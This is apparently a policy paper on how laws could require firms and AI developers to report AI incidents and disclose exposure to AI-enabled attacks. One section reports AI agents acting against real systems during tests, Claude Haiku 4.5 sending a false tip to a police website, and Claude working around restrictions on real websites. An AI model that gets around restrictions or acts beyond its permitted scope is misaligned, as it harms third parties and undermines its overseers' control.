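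Eight of the 27 provisions use a reporting channel created by an earlier law on financial crime, cyber incidents, data protection or online safety. This is quick and cheap to set up, because the regulator already knows the companies and can inspect them. But companies usually still have to report only the kinds of events that the earlier law covered. Suppose an AI coding assistant has put the same weak log-in check into the software of 500 companies. Until an intruder uses it, there has been no data breach, outage or suspicious payment, so none of the companies has to report it.

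Israel and Korea have adapted the reporting trigger to AI, at least in guidance. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells banks and other reporting bodies to file a report when generative AI or a deepfake gives rise to suspicion, either in their own dealings or in a customer's conduct. The authority can then pick out the AI cases, which isn't possible with CERT-In's categories. Korea's financial regulators ask firms to immediately report any actual or possible AI incident that could grow into systemic risk. This request comes closer than any other provision in the survey to a duty to report exposure, but it is voluntary and covers only one industry.

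Under every provision, an organisation reports only on what it controls. None creates a body to compare reports from different developers or combine them with reports from the companies that use the models. A regulator could receive reports from five developers whose models share a weakness and treat them as five separate problems. This gap may matter more for systemic risk than the lack of fines.

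### When developers report on themselves

Much of what the public knows about misbehaving AI comes from companies that didn't have to disclose it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and two developers reported that AI agents had acted against real systems or people during tests. Schwab and colleagues write that the institute counted 19 such events in ten test runs.

That same month, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

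Anthropic's own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, describes several cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

A single false tip that nobody acts on does little damage, but the police would have wasted time on it and had no way of knowing that a machine wrote it. A company whose network is entered by an outside AI agent may also not know that a machine is responsible.

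Existing law would probably not have required a report of this event. Nobody died or suffered serious harm, so it falls well short of California's threshold and very likely of the EU's. A stricter deadline might not have helped much. Deadlines usually start when a company learns of an incident, and part of the two months passed before Anthropic noticed. To shorten the time before detection, a rule would have to require monitoring as well as reporting.

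Voluntary accounts also can't show whether a problem is growing. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mostly on news reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that such a rise can have at least three causes: each use of AI has become more dangerous, people use it more, or more of the harm gets reported.

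Self-driving cars are an exception, because California requires companies that test them to report collisions and also publishes how far the cars have driven without a human at the wheel, so a collision rate can be calculated. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had no comparable measure of use, so they had to estimate it from the number of people who had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on a software-sharing site. This is a poor substitute, since a criminal can use a program for years without bookmarking it.

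Strong claims spread despite such gaps. In 2026 a blog post from the AI Incident Database described deepfake fraud as a default business model. Four days later the *Guardian* ran a headline about fraud "on an industrial scale" and attributed the finding to a study. Deepfake fraud may well have reached that scale, but nobody had the figures to show it.

### Pledges and bills

In autumn 2026, governments and developers agreed to do more, mostly voluntarily. On 29 September, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These auditors might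 find incidents that a developer had missed or kept quiet about, but they will examine AI developers, not the retailers and hospitals that criminals attack with AI.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines, and that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An alert from Microsoft or OpenAI, both of which signed, could still reach many potential victims if the signatories passed it on quickly.

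In the US Congress, three proposals would go further, but none had become law by 4 December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) sets out what they have in common. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws. They differ in how much else they demand:

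- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

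The evaluations would help indirectly with exposure. A regulator that knew a new model could break into most networks in an hour could warn companies before the model's release, though it still wouldn't know which of them were running old servers. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would most affect the reporting of incidents. It would give someone in the position of the Philadelphia police a claim against the developer, and so a reason to investigate strange messages. It would also give the developer a new reason to keep quiet about any case that outsiders hadn't traced to its model. Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until the middle of 2028.

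## How could a duty to disclose exposure to AI-enabled threats be designed?

Suppose AI agents find an unknown flaw in accounting software that 300 firms use. One is a payment processor, a firm that moves money between shoppers, shops and banks, with revenue of $8 billion a year. Thieves exploit the flaw to send themselves $15 million of the processor's own money. They copy no personal data, and customers notice nothing.

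| Regime | Does anyone have to hear about the theft? |
|---|---|
| SEC cyber rule | Probably not, because the company can judge the loss immaterial |
| US state breach laws and the GDPR | No, because the thieves took no personal data |
| US critical-infrastructure act | Not yet. Once the rule is in force, probably within 72 hours |
| Other US banking rules | It depends on the processor's licences and its contracts with banks |
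| EU's DORA | Probably, for a processor licensed in the EU, since the loss far exceeds €100,000 |
| India's cyber rule | Yes, within six hours, for a processor operating in India |
| AI laws in the EU, California and New York | Not from the processor. The AI's developer might have to report if it learned of the theft and the harm was serious enough |

An American processor could therefore choose not to disclose the theft, perhaps lawfully. The loss is 0.19% of its revenue, and Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* notes that even a ransomware attack may not be material, depending on the company's size.

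If thieves take $15 million from each of 300 firms, the total is $4.5 billion, but nobody has a duty to add up the losses.

### Whom to bind, and what sets off the duty

The processor gains nothing by warning the other 299 firms, so a duty has to bind firms whose problems spread to others, whether or not they have public shareholders. Securities law is a poor way to identify those firms. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes bringing more private companies under it by undoing a 2012 US law that raised the registration threshold from 500 to 2,000 shareholders. It also suggests requiring registration once a company has raised $1 billion privately. The proposal mainly targets AI developers such as OpenAI, so it would reach few of the unlisted firms that run the same accounting software.

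Members of Congress have also focused on developers. A draft bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran would give developers seven days to report security breaches, safety incidents and dangerous capabilities to the Commerce Department, according to Collab365's *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures*. A broader draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte includes reporting duties for developers, according to PYMNTS, a payments news site.

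A better test of exposure is how many other firms rely on a company. By that test, the accounting software supplier comes first, because it has the list of 300 customers and can reach them all within an hour.

A duty also needs a trigger that the company can't interpret in its own favor. A materiality standard lets the processor decide for itself whether to disclose, and a trigger set at, say, 0.5% of revenue would let it withhold any loss below $40 million. A fixed threshold such as $1 million would cover the theft, and would also cover a deepfake payment fraud as long as the rule refers to the loss and not to a break-in. Losses with a common cause should count together, or companies would split them to stay under the threshold.

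Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the EU's duty to report incidents with high-risk AI depends on harm, not compromise, so it doesn't cover a hijacked AI agent that has not yet hurt anyone. The processor should have to report as soon as it finds an intruder in a system that moves money, before anyone has counted the losses.

The SEC is unlikely to write such a rule. Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, says its requirements should "avoid compelling the disclosure of immaterial information", but a fixed trigger applies whether or not the information is material. An agency responsible for cyber defence or financial stability would be better suited to write the rule.

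### Which facts to ask for

If a law requires every company it covers to measure the same few facts about its exposure, none of them can appear not to have checked. The best facts to require are easy to count and come from records companies already keep.

| Exposure field | What the company would state | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared suppliers | The software and AI models behind each critical service, including those inside other suppliers' products | Regulator; the public sees industry totals |
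| Time to repair | Share of flaws with a published fix that are still open after 14 days | Regulator at once; the public a year later |
| Checks against impersonation | Share of payments over $100,000 that need a second person and a call to a known number | Regulator; the public sees industry totals |
| Help on call | Whether a contract guarantees that incident responders start within a day | Everyone |

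The wording of each field can change which company looks safer. Suppose company A repairs 90 of its 100 flaws in two days and leaves the other ten open for 200 days, while company B repairs all 100 in ten days. A's median repair time is two days and B's is ten, so A looks five times as fast. A field for the share of flaws still open after 14 days would show 10% for A and zero for B, which better reflects the risk because an intruder needs only one open flaw.

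If industry totals for payment checks were published, companies that check every large payment would announce it. Fraudsters could then guess that companies that say nothing don't. But a second check is cheap to add, so a year's notice before the first publication would give every company time to add one and avoid being identified this way.

Strauss and colleagues propose adding a related field to the annual report, in which companies would describe their reliance on outside AI models, important data sources or a single cloud company. Machine-readable tags would let analysts compare the answers. This would help outsiders see which companies share an AI supplier, but the proposal concerns a company's own use of AI and has no equivalent for accounting software.

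Incident reports need different fields, such as the affected product, how the intruder got in, the size of the loss and whether the intruder still has access. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend fixed categories instead of free text, with each category broad enough to contain several reports. "Payment processor, loss over $10 million" might identify one company, while "financial firm, loss over $1 million" could cover dozens. But if categories are too broad, analysts can't tell one kind of attack from another.

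If an attacker takes over a company's own AI agent, the experts in that study would also have the company record what the agent was allowed to do on its own, what it did, which tools it used, on whose authority it acted, and what it read from or wrote to its memory. They say the company should send only part of the evidence it keeps. EU law requires companies to keep logs of high-risk AI for at least six months, which may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually.

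Incident reports should include a field for whether the attacker used AI. A company could choose "confirmed", "strong" or "suspected" (the grades in *AI Hacking Incidents*), "no sign" or "cannot tell", and state what kind of evidence it has. The agency could then ask AI developers to search their logs for the same attack. The FBI already keeps a similar count. FGS Global's *As SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules Change* reports that victims told the bureau of more than $893 million in losses to AI-enabled fraud in 2025, and that the bureau thinks the true figure is far higher.

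### Two deadlines and a promise

Suppose the agents rob five firms an hour, so they need 60 hours to reach all 300. If the first victim notices at once and every warned firm switches the software off, the savings depend on when the warning goes out.

| Warning sent after | Firms already robbed | Losses avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 20 | $4.2 billion |
| 24 hours | 120 | $2.7 billion |
| 72 hours | 300 | Nothing |

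Some warnings will be false. If switching the software off for a day costs each firm $200,000, a false alarm costs the 300 firms $60 million. A four-hour warning would be worth sending with up to 70 false alarms for every real attack, although firms would probably start ignoring warnings long before false alarms were that frequent.

A company in the middle of an attack can't write much in four hours, so the first report should cover only which product the intruder used, whether the intruder still has access, what other users should switch off and whom to call. The agency would tell other users what to switch off without naming the victim or describing the flaw. The company could submit the full set of fields after 30 days, when the responders have less to do. The clock should run from the first alert in the company's logs that led to the discovery, since a company that picks its own date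 of discovery can give itself more time.

Lawyers will still advise against hasty reports that plaintiffs might quote, so the duty should come with a safe harbour. The pending US rule on critical infrastructure already keeps reports out of evidence, and companies that report to CISA voluntarily can have their reports protected from public release, as Mascellino notes. The safe harbour should also cover the written investigation that follows, because lawyers now tell investigators not to write one. It should not cover the old servers themselves, which any agency could still investigate, and a company that reports late, lies or deletes logs should lose it. The EU's aviation law combines a duty to report with protection from punishment, which Pustozerova and colleagues cite as evidence that the two are compatible.

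SEC chairman Paul Atkins has suggested a safe harbour for companies that leave the effects of a publicised event out of their risk disclosures if the event is likely to affect most companies, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. A wave of AI-enabled attacks might qualify. The safe harbour could reduce boilerplate, since companies would no longer need to repeat the same warning. But it could also protect a company far more exposed than its peers, unless the SEC limited it to effects that are no worse than average.

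### Finding the firms that keep quiet

The fine needed to make companies report depends on how often the authority catches those that stay silent. If reporting costs $5 million and audits expose 3% of silent firms, Laube and Böhme's condition requires a fine of about $160 million.

Smaller fines can be enough if the authority has sources of information besides audits. It could compare the reports it receives with the victims that ransomware gangs name on their leak sites, and it could reward employees who reveal a hidden incident. If the comparison exposes 20% of silent firms and whistleblowers expose 10%, and these chances are independent of each other and of the audits, the combined chance of detection is 30% and a fine of about $12 million is enough. The authority would need to check the leak-site claims, because gangs sometimes name companies they never breached.

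The processor's theft would never appear on a leak site, because the thieves already have the money and would have no reason to extort the firm. Audits and whistleblowers alone would expose it about 13% of the time, so the fine would have to be about $34 million to deter concealment. A fine of 0.5% of revenue, or $40 million for the processor, would be enough. Regulators have asked for far more. Allmendinger and colleagues list EU fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for the largest online platforms and British fines of up to 10% for online services.

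They also argue that a large enough fine turns harm to outsiders into a financial risk that belongs in the company's filings.

The authority could impose a much smaller penalty on a company that never noticed the intruder, if its logs are complete and show that nobody saw the alert.

### Four options

Published proposals fall into three groups. A fourth option would combine parts of them.

| Option | Who favours it | Best case | Main weakness | The $15 million theft |
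|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce existing principles without a new rule | SEC chairman Atkins | A few large penalties make companies careful, at little cost | Does nothing about losses that are immaterial to each firm | Stays hidden |
| Standard public disclosure | Strauss and colleagues; the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee | Investors compare companies and push the weak ones to improve | Too slow for warnings, and can help attackers | Hidden if the test is materiality, public if the trigger is fixed |
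| Confidential reporting with published totals | Congress, in the act CISA is putting into force | An agency sees the pattern and warns others | Investors and customers can't identify the weak firms | Reported, but not public |
| Layered duty: regulator, then affected firms, then investors | Nobody has proposed the whole | Each group gets what it needs in time to use it | Complicated, and depends on a capable regulator | Reported within hours, public within months |

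#### Enforcing the existing rules

Under existing rules, Altaba, formerly Yahoo, paid $35 million in 2018 for failing to disclose a huge data breach, and Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 for misleading investors about the misuse of users' data. Courts and the SEC have objected in particular when a company describes an event as a hypothetical risk after it has happened.

Strauss and colleagues agree that enforcement improves disclosure, though they also want new rules. But the SEC has pulled back from such cases, and the processor in the example has not misled anyone.

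#### Standard public disclosure

Strauss and colleagues want a new item on Form 8-K for AI incidents, modelled on the SEC's cyber rule. They collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025 and used a language model to classify the tone of the 7,440 with enough text. About 67% were positive and 18% negative. This fits the prediction that companies volunteer good news, though the study can't show how much bad news there was to report.

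The new item would still not cover the processor, because it would apply when a company's use of AI has a meaningful effect on its business, for example when a model misprices loans or a supplier cuts off access to a model. Strauss and colleagues also judge that the cyber rule "seems to have worked", but the number of incidents companies announce in 8-K filings has not clearly risen.

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee instead recommended adding AI disclosures to existing disclosure items (Crowell & Moring, *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Commissioner Hester Peirce questioned whether the SEC needs to "force conformity" when companies use AI so differently. That objection is weaker for exposure to AI-enabled threats, because criminals attack hospitals and retailers through the same software.

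Information about a firm's exposure would help attackers more than news of a past attack does, so some of the exposure fields in the table are not public.

#### Confidential reporting

CISA's Chris Butera argued for this option in November 2026, saying that "one organization's detection is another's protection". If 300 firms name the same product and each faces a $15 million problem, the agency can see that the total is $4.5 billion, while each firm sees only its own part.

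Publishing totals has its own risk. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could file false reports to learn about a competitor. If the agency publishes a total of 12 incidents in a category and a rival made up 11 of them, the rival knows that one was real. The agency could prevent this by accepting reports only from contacts that companies register in advance, and by not publishing small totals.

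Investors would still not know which firms had lost money. That may be tolerable for one $15 million loss at a company this size, but investors would want to know if the same company were robbed four times.

#### A layered duty

Under a layered duty, the processor would report within four hours, and the agency would warn the software's other users as soon as it could. After 90 days, the processor would state publicly how much it had lost, to the nearest $5 million, and whether it had repaired the flaw. A fixed date is safer than "the next quarterly report" because the SEC has proposed letting companies report every six months, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Rulemaking Updates Capital Markets Edition* (2026).

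The later public statement could discourage companies from reporting confidentially, because a company that expects publicity has more reason to hide an incident from the agency. Limiting the statement to the loss and the repair, and requiring it whether or not the company had reported, would reduce this effect. The agency would also have to work at night and at weekends. If it took a day to pass on each report, the four-hour deadline would prevent no more losses than a 24-hour one.

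### Objections

#### Companies will write boilerplate

Companies would write boilerplate if the duty asked for descriptions, as happened with the SEC's annual questions about cyber procedures. A figure such as "10% of flaws still open after 14 days" is harder to turn into boilerplate. Companies would try to improve the number without improving their defences, for example by excluding old systems from the count, so auditors would need to check which systems it covers.

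#### Companies will stop testing

A duty to publish test results can discourage a company from testing. None of the exposure fields above depends on such a test. The time to repair a flaw should be counted from the day the supplier publishes a fix, not the day the company notices the flaw, so that a company can't improve its score by noticing late. Results of voluntary penetration tests should stay private. A company might still avoid tests for fear of lawsuits, but the lawyers and investigators interviewed by Schwarcz and colleagues thought this was rare.

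#### A wave of attacks will swamp the agency

If all 300 victims had answered 40 questions each in the first hours, CISA would have had 12,000 answers to read. Asking four questions each would reduce that to 1,200 answers, which software can sort by product. Once 20 firms have reported the same flaw, the agency could let the rest send a single line saying that they are affected too. CISA is already short of staff and would still need people to decide which warnings to send.

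#### Small firms can't afford it

If compliance costs every firm $50,000 a year, that is 1% of revenue for a firm that takes in $5 million and less than 0.001% for the processor. Pressure to exempt small firms is already strong. The SEC proposed in May 2026 to let more listed companies use its lighter requirements, according to WilmerHale. CISA held town halls this year to gather comments on "refining the scope and burden" of its own rule (Mayer Brown, 2026).

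Cheap automated attacks reach small firms too, so a full exemption would leave a large gap in reporting. Suppliers can provide much of the missing information. The maker of the accounting software can often tell how many customers run an old version, and the company that manages a small firm's computers can send the four-hour report for it. A small firm would then complete no exposure fields and would report only incidents it handled alone.

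#### Nobody can say reliably whether AI was involved

This objection defeats a duty that applies only to AI-enabled attacks, because a company could escape it by saying that it couldn't tell whether AI was used. Under the design above, the processor has to report the theft whether a person or an AI found the flaw. Some companies might also claim AI involvement too readily, since an AI attack is less embarrassing than a breach through an old password. Asking companies what kind of evidence they have makes both errors easier to spot. The agency should publish the share of "cannot tell" reports along with the other grades, so that readers don't mistake better evidence for a rise in AI attacks.

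### Bringing it in by stages

The SEC's advisory committee suggested up to a year between new guidance and its start. A duty with this many parts needs longer. Most firms failed some of the data checks in the EU's trial of its supplier registers, so companies should practise before any fines apply. One possible order is:

1. In the first year, agencies agree on a single form, and banks and software suppliers test it as volunteers.
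2. In the second year, financial firms and suppliers of widely used software and AI models start sending four-hour reports.
3. In the third year, half of these companies, chosen by lot, start reporting the exposure fields. The rest follow a year later.
4. In the fifth year, the agency starts publishing totals, and the statements to investors begin.

The lottery would provide the comparison group that the SEC's cyber rule lacks. If the early group repairs flaws faster than the late one, the exposure fields are probably the reason. The comparison can't measure the value of warnings, because both groups receive them.

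Regulators should decide what to measure before the first report arrives:

- the hours between the first alert in a company's logs and its report;
- the share of a product's users that attackers hit after the first warning;
- the share of flaws still open after 14 days, in the early and late groups;
- how many security tests each group buys;
- the share of victims named on leak sites that had already reported;
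- the staff time that each report takes.

The number of reports is a bad measure of success. Suppose reports rise from 100 to 200 in a year, while the share of genuine leak-site victims that had reported rises from 25% to 50%. If that share holds for other victims, there were about 400 attacks in both years, and companies hid fewer of them in the second. Voluntary records can also lag badly. Abraham and colleagues found that incidents with self-driving cars took an average of 170 days to enter the public database they studied.

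If the early group is not repairing flaws faster after two years, lawmakers should drop every exposure field except the supplier list, which the agency needs to know whom to call when the first four-hour report comes in.
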